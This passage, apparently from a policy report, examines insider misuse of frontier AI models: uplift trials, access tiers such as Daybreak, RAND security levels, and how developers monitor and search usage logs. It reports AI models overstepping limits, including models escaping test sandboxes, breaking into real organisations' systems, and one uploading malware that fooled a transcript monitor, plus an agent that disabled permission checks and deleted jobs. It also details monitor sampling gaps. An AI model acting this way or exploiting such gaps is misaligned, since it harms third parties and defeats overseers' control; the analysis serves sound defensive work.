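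This does not show that the models were useless, because the trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit at the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

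The uplift in the formula is the absolute increase in a person's chance of success, which depends on their starting chance as well as on a ratio like this. Multiplying a 5% chance by 1.4 adds two percentage points, but multiplying a 0.01% chance by 1.4 adds only 0.004. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, and gave participants separate tasks that they did not have to combine into one project. Someone acting alone would have had to get the laboratory and materials, work out the tasks and combine them.

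The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while the other group increasingly believed they were missing out.

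Models of the same generation helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison.

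The two ratios measure different things, so they do not show that models help three times as much on a computer as in a laboratory. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can give a beginner an expert's answers without giving them an expert's laboratory skills. A developer that relies only on written tests may therefore overestimate the danger from beginners.

### Skilled users and newer models

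Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A model would probably be more useful to insiders than it was to the study's participants. AI researchers know how to get good work out of a model, and some insiders have scientific training that would help them spot its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Insiders may also have months to use a newer model that doesn't refuse requests.

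Anthropic's virology trial of the helpful-only Mythos Preview comes closer to this situation. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no experience with biological weapons. They had 16 hours, spread over three days, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

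The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6. The six people who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Anthropic had decided before the trial to treat an average below 1.8 as notable, and no group's average was near that. Even the best protocol written with each model contained two critical failures.

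One critical failure ruins the procedure, so none of these protocols would have worked, and the trial recorded no increase in the chance of success. But a protocol with four mistakes leaves an expert less to correct than one with seven, so the model may have brought some people closer to succeeding. A perfect protocol would still be hard to carry out, and Anthropic stresses that this virus work is difficult even for experts.

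The groups were too small for precise comparisons. In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group with Opus 4.6, though they had four days instead of three. Anthropic also describes only the Mythos version as helpful-only, so refusals may have held back the people who used Opus 4.6. If so, the later trial is a poor measure of how much Mythos Preview's greater ability alone matters, but a fairer measure of an insider's advantage, since an insider may have both a stronger model and fewer refusals.

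Anthropic ran further trials for Mythos 5. In one, seven chemists with PhDs used the model to plan attacks with novel chemical agents, while three others had only the internet. The model provided significant uplift, and participants felt it made up for expertise they lacked. In another, five teams, each with a biologist, an expert on operations and a skilled user of language models, planned biological attacks. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. These teams assessed their own uplift, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that had no model.

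The most striking result came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had to design a defence for rice against an engineered fungus. Three were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that such work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, but the pairs took 16 hours.

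Chance could explain why the generalists won, since there were only three pairs on each side. The time saved is harder to attribute to chance, although it depends on the graders' estimate and nobody carried out the plans. The exercise suggests that one person who knows biology and another who knows how to use models could be more dangerous together than either would be alone. AI developers employ many people who know how to use models, which is another reason to take collusion seriously.

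Anthropic's findings about who gains most from a model seem to conflict. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model provided more capability to chemistry users who had more expertise. Both could be true if a chemist learns most from a model about biology but still produces the most dangerous work in chemistry, where they can correct its mistakes. In that case, trials with novices will underestimate the uplift for skilled insiders.

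All these trials concern biology or chemistry, where an attacker still needs a laboratory. Hacking doesn't require one, and a model like Mythos Preview can carry out many of the steps itself, so a user's own skill would matter much less. A developer that used these trials to estimate the risk of hacking by its staff would probably far underestimate it.

### The method in NIST's draft guidance

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a more detailed method. The draft, known as NIST AI 800-1, offers voluntary guidelines to developers.

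Before training a model, a developer predicts what it will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. The developer then writes "threat profiles" that describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which tasks the model would help with, and what harm would follow. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It has to consider how many malicious people there may be, what they want, which tools they already have, and what other barriers they face, such as controls on dangerous materials.

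These are roughly the inputs of the illustrative formula, with two improvements. The developer also considers severity, and it has to look at each step of an attack separately. Looking at the steps separately can change the estimate a great deal. If only 1 person in 1,000 can do one step of an attack and the model doesn't help with that step, then perfect help with every other step cannot raise the chance of success above 1 in 1,000.

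The institute also suggests that developers compare their past predictions with what happened after similar models came into use, which would gradually show how accurate their estimates were. It acknowledges difficulties, including that imitating an attacker realistically may be too dangerous or unethical. A year before Hong and colleagues published their trial, it also warned that cheap tests can make a model look dangerous when more realistic ones would not.

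The IAPS guide is more useful on misuse by insiders because it lists the evidence that a developer should collect about its own staff. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft discusses insiders mainly as a way to gain unauthorised access to a model or its weights. It defines "unauthorized use", in which a person misuses legitimate access, as a separate problem. An employee who uses an approved model to break into a bank falls under this definition. A developer that considered insiders only where the draft mentions them could protect its weights well and still overlook this employee. The draft is better on timing because it recommends testing a model's abilities during training as well as afterwards, which partly meets METR's request.

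NIST's guidance on managing misuse risk seems to have stalled. NIST released a second draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first, and accepted comments until 15 March, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, still lists the guidance as "processing consultation" in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

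In October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It covers incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take, so it does not replace the unfinished draft on deliberate misuse by people.

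## Deciding who gets which kind of access

A developer can choose who uses its model and what each person can do with it, though it cannot control how many people want to misuse it. It can check people before giving them access, limit what that access covers, require a colleague to approve dangerous actions, and withdraw access when the work is done.

### From hiring to departure

A developer can start by vetting people before hiring them for sensitive jobs. It can confirm their identity and work history and check for a criminal record or ties to a foreign government. This makes it harder for a spy to get a job under a false name. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how attackers might steal a model, the US research organisation RAND (2024) lists "candidate placement" (getting the attacker's own person hired) among the methods a developer should expect.

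The same list includes bribery and extortion, which can turn someone who was honest when hired. Vetting also lacks a strong scientific basis. Many customary practices for managing human insiders have little solid evidence behind them, according to RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*.

When very few applicants are dangerous, even a good check will flag mostly honest people. In an invented example, 5 of 5,000 applicants intend harm, and a check flags 80% of them and 2% of everyone else. The check would let one dangerous applicant through and flag the other four, along with about 100 honest applicants. Only about 1 in 26 of those flagged would be dangerous.

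A developer can base employees' access on their roles. An administrator gives each role, such as safety tester or data engineer, a set of permissions that everyone in the role receives. This keeps the developer's accountants, for example, from opening a helpful-only model. But it does little to stop misuse by the people whose work is most sensitive, such as safety testers, because they need access to that model.

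People also accumulate roles when they change teams and keep their old permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page for the company's biology models, warns administrators that switching off a permission in one role doesn't block it for a user who has another role that grants it.

A stricter rule, which security specialists call least privilege, gives each person only the access that their current task requires. It is especially useful for protecting weights. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require free access to the files that store its weights, so a developer can put those files behind an interface that runs the model but resists copying. An engineer could then test the model without being able to steal it, but could still ask it for help with a break-in.

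Least privilege often fails because it is inconvenient. Researchers cannot always predict what access they will need, and a manager who is tired of approving requests may grant everything at once. Someone may make a private copy of sensitive files because the official route is slow, and a thief can then take that copy.

For a few especially dangerous acts, such as exporting weights or switching off classifiers, a developer can require approval from two or more people. This stops a person acting alone and can catch mistakes. However, the software has to enforce the rule. xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's system prompt, but someone bypassed it to make a change in May 2025.

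Even an enforced two-person rule fails if the two people collude, or if the second approves everything without reading it. An employee may also be afraid to refuse a request from the chief executive. Because each approval takes a colleague's time, the rule is practical only for rare acts. No developer could require a second signature for every question its staff ask a model, so this control does almost nothing to prevent direct misuse.

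Access should end when the task does. Otherwise a contractor who left in March might still be able to use the model in June, and so might anyone who stole the contractor's password. Credentials that expire automatically are safer than relying on a manager to remember to revoke them. But ending access does not remove what a former employee has learned. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some techniques for building better models.

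Developers can also deny access to people who should have it. After its own error in 2026, OpenAI told some members of its cybersecurity programme to verify their identity and reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

### RAND's five security levels

Many people who discuss the security of model weights use a scale from RAND's 2024 study. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government and industry security specialists, AI company staff and two specialists in insider threats. They sorted attackers into five grades by resources and abilities, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. With the experts' help, they then scored how likely each grade was to succeed with each method against an average technology company.

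Each security level is the protection needed to stop the matching grade of attacker. A defence against an attack method belongs to the lowest level at which attackers could realistically use that method.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers |
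| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

The experts disagreed about many methods, particularly those of the strongest attackers, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Level 3 attackers include disgruntled employees, but an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service has that service's resources and presumably belongs at level 4 or 5.

The scale also covers only theft of weights. RAND deliberately left out misuse of legitimate access, so even reaching level 5 would not show that a company was safe from direct misuse by its staff.

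Developers rarely say which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says this information is not public and can only estimate it. Anthropic came close to disclosing its level in its February 2026 risk report, which said the company believed most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its more capable models, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing".

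Anthropic did not assign a RAND level to this. Level 3 is supposed to cover at least some insiders, so the statement suggests that the company was between levels 2 and 3. In June it still did not think it could reliably keep out a determined state attacker.

Level 5 is far above this. A first version of detailed requirements for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026. A company may not be able to reach Level 5 alone, and Acharya and Delaney want the US government to give developers intelligence support.

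### Choosing among outsiders

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can let outsiders use it through an interface that the developer monitors, with different safeguards for different users. To do this well, the developer needs to know who the users are. AI developers call this "know your customer", a term borrowed from banks, many of which have to identify their customers.

An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to come back under another name, and it gives investigators a starting point. It does not reveal what a person intends, and it is weak evidence of who uses the account later, because keys are stolen and sold.

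A user's identity matters most when harmless and harmful requests look the same, as they often do in security work. If a model refuses them all, engineers lose a useful tool. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders had encountered high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026. Trusted-access programmes try to solve this by giving vetted people a version of the model that refuses fewer requests.

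Anthropic vets some users manually and exempts them from the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 of these exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic used to exempt everyone at a large organisation, but since November 2025 it has exempted only individual employees who can show that they need it.

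US government users with Secret or Top Secret clearance can also use Anthropic's models without classifiers, on isolated government networks. Anthropic sets no limit on the number of these users, and millions of people hold such clearances. Anthropic relies on the government's vetting, which is far more thorough than anything a company could do for ordinary customers, but RAND points out that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches.

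Anthropic considered it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would exploit an exemption by getting approved or by stealing an approved customer's key. But at the time, its roughly 50,000 raters had the same access by mistake, so outside government far more people had it by accident than through vetting.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's Daybreak, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, gives cybersecurity workers models with fewer restrictions. It has two tiers, Blue and Red, introduced in August 2026.

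Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. They also need a physical security key, a small device used when signing in, so that someone who steals only the password cannot get into the account. Organisations describe their security work and the tasks they want help with. Red is for approved organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals, and involves stronger checks. Buying a subscription does not guarantee admission to either tier.

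Several of OpenAI's general models refuse Blue members less often on defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs. The company's strongest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue members but refuse Red members less often. Red members can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to break into systems they have permission to test. Using a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval, and API requests to it must come from network addresses approved in advance, so a stolen key alone would not be enough to use it.

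The two tiers differ greatly in what a malicious member could do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using advanced requests, such as getting around a login system or combining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the separate filters around the model but not the refusals trained into it, and those refusals stopped nearly all of these requests.

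GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks but did worse in a test of finding and reporting flaws. On the hardest test of building attacks, Sol with Blue access did best within the standard limit on steps. Someone who got around Sol's refusals might therefore get much of what Red offers without applying for it.

Red access would still be valuable to a criminal or to a dishonest employee of an approved company. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges.

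Customers also accept legal terms. Under the version OpenAI used in August 2026, before it adopted the new name on its form, a customer promises that its application is accurate and that it will report changes. It may give access only to its own staff who have a valid need, may not share or sell that access without written permission, and must immediately report any suspected misuse. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary. If a customer breaks the terms and somebody sues, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply.

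These terms give an established company good reason to supervise its staff, but they would do less to deter an employee who planned to disappear or a front company with nothing to lose.

Daybreak's settings also apply the principle of least privilege. The reduced restrictions are off by default, and an administrator chooses which staff or projects can use them. On newer models, users generally have to turn them on for each piece of work. This limits accidents and the damage from a stolen account, but a malicious user with permission can still turn them on.

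The customer's own clients normally cannot use Daybreak. Security firms in a separate partner programme, such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, may use the models on clients' behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access stays with the firm. This lets more organisations benefit without holding an account, but OpenAI depends on each partner to choose and supervise the people who do the work.

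OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but together with other safeguards they meaningfully reduce the risk. That seems plausible, but OpenAI's descriptions of the programme give no figures for rejected applicants or for members caught misusing their access, so outsiders cannot tell how good its vetting is.

For biology, OpenAI offers the GPT-Rosalind models, also in two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier work and includes the strongest models. Each organisation needs approval for its tier. Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate plan, in which the laboratory's head manages access.

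A third programme lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's general models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form asks applicants to confirm that they have controls against their own insiders, including regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI needs many of the same controls itself, and a ticked box on a form is weak evidence that a customer has them.

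### What experts think of these measures

Few people have measured how much these controls reduce misuse, so some of the evidence is expert opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. The specialists' fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. About 41% worked in academia, 40% in non-profits and only 8% in industry.

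The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information highest, with 70% to 91% agreeing that it would work, depending on the risk. The range was 70% to 86% for assessing risks before release and 62% to 87% for outside audits before release. At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible.

Between 59% and 79% of the experts thought a measure that included approval by several people was effective. The measure also included board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards and internal audit teams, so the result does not show what the experts thought of the approval rule alone.

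The survey also covered identity checks, access for vetted researchers and staged release, but none was among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues identified as priorities. This is weak evidence against them, because the eight had to do well against all four risks. Checking a customer's passport might help keep a terrorist away from a model, but it would not stop a model from discriminating against job applicants.

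The respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that developers implemented it well, and that competent regulators supervised the developers. In practice, controls often fail because people implement them poorly, as when Anthropic left its classifiers off for its raters.

### The costs of restricting access

Each approval takes time, and a researcher who waits two days for permission to run a short experiment may stop proposing such experiments. Security work can suffer too. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, told OpenAI that the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. This is a customer's praise on the seller's own website, but it suggests what defenders may lose without access to such a model.

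Developers can reduce the delay by reserving strict controls for the few most dangerous permissions. Staff could use an ordinary model for ordinary work without approval, and would need it only to copy weights or open a helpful-only version. The delay would then mainly affect a small number of specialists.

Another problem is that developers decide who may study them. For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and interviewed outside researchers. They found that a developer could favour research that matched its own priorities or threatened its business less. Researchers who tested a model's safeguards also risked having their accounts suspended, and few developers had an adequate appeals process.

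Harrington and Vermeulen recommend faster appeals, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and, in the longer term, an access programme run by an independent intermediary. The last would deal with the conflict of interest most directly, but the intermediary would still need to vet people and protect its own systems, since it could become another route to the models.

Access programmes have grown since 2024, but the developer usually still decides who gets access. OpenAI can end a customer's access to Daybreak at its sole discretion. That discretion makes sense when OpenAI suspects an attack, but it could also discourage a customer from publishing criticism.

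The third drawback is delay. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written about four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, argues against it, mainly because of the risk that AI systems, or a few people who control them, could take over. It argues that if a developer's staff already use a model to build its successor, the decisive steps happen inside the company. Holding back the public version then doesn't prevent those steps, and it leaves outsiders further behind.

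According to the essay, when developers delay a model's public release, the public has less time to understand what new models can do, and fewer people have tools to defend themselves or do safety research. Sharing the model with selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release. The essay tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

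Public release also gives the model to criminals. According to the essay, delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term and has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years. In the long run, delay is probably harmful, because gradual release lets society learn about the risks and prepare. The essay also describes the risk of catastrophic misuse from models like Mythos Preview as quite low, but gives no estimate to support this.

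That judgement leaves out much of the harm that a delay might prevent. A wave of break-ins to hospital computer systems would be terrible, even if it weren't a global catastrophe. When a model can find flaws faster than anyone can repair them, giving software makers a few weeks' head start seems well worthwhile. The case for waiting weakens as they repair the flaws, while the drawbacks of unequal access continue, so a developer should be able to say what a delay is for and when it will end.

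The right kind of access also differs between fields. The essay suggests that attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, and that refusals harm defenders less in biology. A developer could therefore release a model widely with strict limits on dangerous biology, and give security workers fuller access sooner.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 roughly followed this approach. The public no longer had to wait to use the model for most purposes, but the gap remained in hacking and biology, where an insider or a partner's employee could do the most harm.

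## Monitoring use and responding to misuse

Vetting people before giving them access to a model does not reveal what they will later do with it. A developer therefore also has to record how people use its models, search the records for signs of harm, and act on what it finds.

### One request through a monitored system

Suppose a customer asks a model how a certain piece of malware spreads between computers. The developer's software logs the request, storing its text, the time, and the account that sent it, along with the model's answer.

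A classifier then scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful. If the score is above the developer's limit, the software blocks the answer. If the score is fairly high but below the limit, the software may allow the answer and flag the exchange for review. A security engineer and a criminal might both ask about the malware, so a well-designed system would probably answer and monitor what the customer asks next.

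A slower, more careful program may check the flagged exchanges and pass the most worrying ones to a human reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read the stored conversations by default. A few approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it. A log that they cannot alter records each access. These controls matter because the reviewers are insiders too, and customers' conversations can contain valuable secrets.

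The reviewer may dismiss the flag, limit what the account can do, or close the account.

A classifier that checks each exchange separately will miss some misuse because an extortion campaign, for example, may consist of hundreds of requests that each look like ordinary office work or programming. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept requests and answers for its most capable models for 30 days so that its systems can look for patterns across them.

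### What differs for staff, contractors and customers

Ordinary customers get the full sequence of safeguards, including classifiers that run while the model answers. Outside testers of models' hacking abilities and some early partners use models with weaker blocking because their work requires it, so logging matters more for them. Contractors who rate answers don't need weaker blocking, but Anthropic's raters had it by mistake for eleven months.

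Anthropic relies heavily on monitors that check records of its own staff's model use afterwards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused commentary on that report, describes how much of the internal traffic these monitors covered. Some monitors check only the model's output, while others also check the request.

| Internal use | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
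|---|---|---|
| Output with written-out reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with written-out reasoning that involves tools | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other traffic through the programming interface that involves tools | Request and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

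A further automated check removes false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read.

These monitors are built to detect misbehavior by models rather than by employees, so they may not flag a model that provides something harmful because an employee asked for it. A monitor that reads only the output also misses the request, which is often the best evidence of what the employee wanted.

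Random sampling is better at finding repeated misuse than a single act. If an employee sent 100 harmful requests and the developer checked a random 0.2% of traffic, it would have about an 18% chance of checking at least one of them. With 1,000 requests, the chance would be about 86%. In either case, the monitor would still have to recognise the request as harmful.

Some internal use was not logged. In one case, an employee whose use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The deletion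 seems to have been an accident, but a malicious employee could have left just as little evidence.

At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Delaney and colleagues want developers who use AI monitors to watch other models to report what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. Regulators would need the same two figures to judge a monitor that watches people.

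### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring has the same problem as vetting, but on a much larger scale. Harmful use is so rare that even when a classifier is very accurate, nearly all the exchanges it flags will be harmless. As an invented example, suppose people have 100 million exchanges with a model, 100 of which are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones.

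It will flag 90 harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand will be correct. At ten minutes each, one person would need nearly 17,000 hours to read all the flagged exchanges, or about nine years of full-time work.

Suppose a slower model then checks each exchange the classifier flagged, using the whole conversation as context. It keeps the flag on 90% of the harmful exchanges and removes it from 99% of the harmless ones.

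| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| In total | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 100,000 |
| Still flagged after the rereading | 81 | About 1,000 |

About one in 13 flagged exchanges is now actually harmful, and a person could read them all in 180 hours. But the change also makes the system miss 19 harmful exchanges instead of 10.

A second check helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If a classifier flags a vaccine researcher because of the technical vocabulary, a second model that reads the same words may make the same error. It will do better if it has new information, such as the account's history or the user's job at a vaccine company.

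Blocking every exchange the classifier flagged would stop one harmless request in a thousand, which most customers could probably tolerate, but closing the accounts behind those requests would punish up to 100,000 innocent people. It therefore makes sense to let a classifier block single answers but have a person decide whether to close an account.

Where misuse is more common, a much larger share of the same classifier's flags are correct. If the 100 harmful exchanges were among only 100,000, perhaps because the developer monitored a small group with unusually dangerous permissions, the classifier would raise about 100 false alarms and 90 true ones, so nearly half its flags would be correct. This is a good reason to monitor the use of helpful-only models more closely than ordinary use, even if the people who have them are as honest as anyone else.

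Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those warnings weren't about misuse by people, but reviewers of misuse may be even more prone to this error, because someone who has just read hundreds of false alarms will expect the next one to be false too.

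### Searching old logs

When a developer discovers a new kind of harm, it can search its logs for earlier cases. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests and broken into real computer systems. It was not searching for people who had misused Claude.

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

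The office of US Representative Casar later complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, tests and dates this review covered, or whether it could rule out other incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for an investigation by METR, the company found a set of tests that its first search had missed. These included a fourth incident, a break-in in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

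Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts, which came from its hacking specialists, many other kinds of tests, training, and logs of agents working for other agents. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed these, which would have taken a person about 80 years of full-time work at one minute per transcript. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

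The result provides very little evidence about misuse by people. An employee who asked a model how to make a nerve agent would not have needed internet access, so the first stage would probably have discarded the conversation. To find such requests, Anthropic would have to run a new search with different criteria, as it did when it looked for biological misuse by its raters.

A search also finds only what the developer recorded and kept. Anthropic found the January incident seven months later because it still had the transcript. If it had deleted its test records after 30 days, as it does with most customers' conversations with its strongest models, it would have had nothing to search.

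Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's routine monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour by its models, because the company noticed the first three incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic has acknowledged that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that watches tests in progress. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The live monitors reliably caught them, but one set that read transcripts afterwards missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library.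 Those monitors missed it because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing around it was real. Monitors that check how people use a model face a similar problem, since someone planning harm can offer an innocent explanation. These monitors need to give more weight to what a person does than to the reasons the person gives.

### Staff privacy

A developer has a strong case for logging how its staff use its models, particularly unreleased ones. Many banks and other large companies already monitor employees for signs of insider threats. But people ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their bosses, and a complete log of an employee's questions could reveal more about that person than their work email does.

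A log of employees' conversations with a model could also help a company find critics. An employee who asks a model to help write a complaint to a regulator has not misused it, but a manager who could read the log might want to know about the complaint. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting searches to serious misuse, keeping the results from employees' own managers, and recording who opens each conversation. It should also tell staff what it monitors, which may deter some misuse.

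Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report how many staff they have flagged as possible risks, without naming anyone, and only as far as employment and privacy law allows.

### Customers who forbid storage

Many banks, hospitals and law firms have legal duties that make it hard to let another company store their data. AI developers have offered some of them "zero data retention", under which automated systems check each request and answer and then discard them. This protects confidential information but prevents developers from looking for patterns over time or searching the logs later.

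When Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage for its strongest models in June 2026, these customers objected. Anthropic argued that checking events one at a time misses campaigns, which is a good argument and, according to ai.rud.is, the standard one for keeping records in any security programme. The records can also protect the customer. Anthropic had seen attackers use stolen accounts and keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several such attacks only by comparing many requests. Still, ai.rud.is expected some heavily regulated customers to leave.

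In September, Anthropic relaxed its requirements for where it stores the data, but not for monitoring. Customers had complained that the 30-day rule made it difficult to use the models with sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

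The new arrangement is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed it with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. A customer can keep the record of its requests and the model's answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this record for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or hacking tools, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.

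If the checks find something, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate. The system entered public beta in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no requests or answers and that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the stored conversations. Anthropic calls an alert a "Safety Case", though the term usually means an argument that a system is safe. On Amazon's Bedrock service and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the checks itself and the data never leaves its systems.

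MindStudio, a software company, argues on its blog that "zero data retention" is a misleading name because Anthropic's systems can still read the data, and suggests "zero data custody" instead. The objection to the name is fair, since somebody does retain the data. But a bank may care much more about whether a stranger at another company can read its clients' data than about whether a program scans it.

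The customer also takes on more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated company's own security team now has to deal with the alerts. A large bank has people for this, but alerts could pile up unread in a smaller firm, and Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for acting on them.

The system seems best suited to catching a thief with a stolen key or a dishonest employee of an honest customer. In both cases the alert reaches people who want to stop the misuse and know much more than Anthropic about what is normal in their business. The system is weaker if the customer is dishonest, because the alert then goes to the wrongdoer. Classifiers still check each request, and Anthropic chooses which organisations are eligible, so this weakness may not matter much for a well-known bank. It would matter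 more if Anthropic extended the arrangement to companies it knows little about.

Separate storage may also make it harder to spot one attacker who uses keys stolen from several customers. Anthropic had said it needed to keep the data partly to compare accounts, and it did not explain in its announcement how the system would compare accounts belonging to different companies.

### When a developer finds misuse

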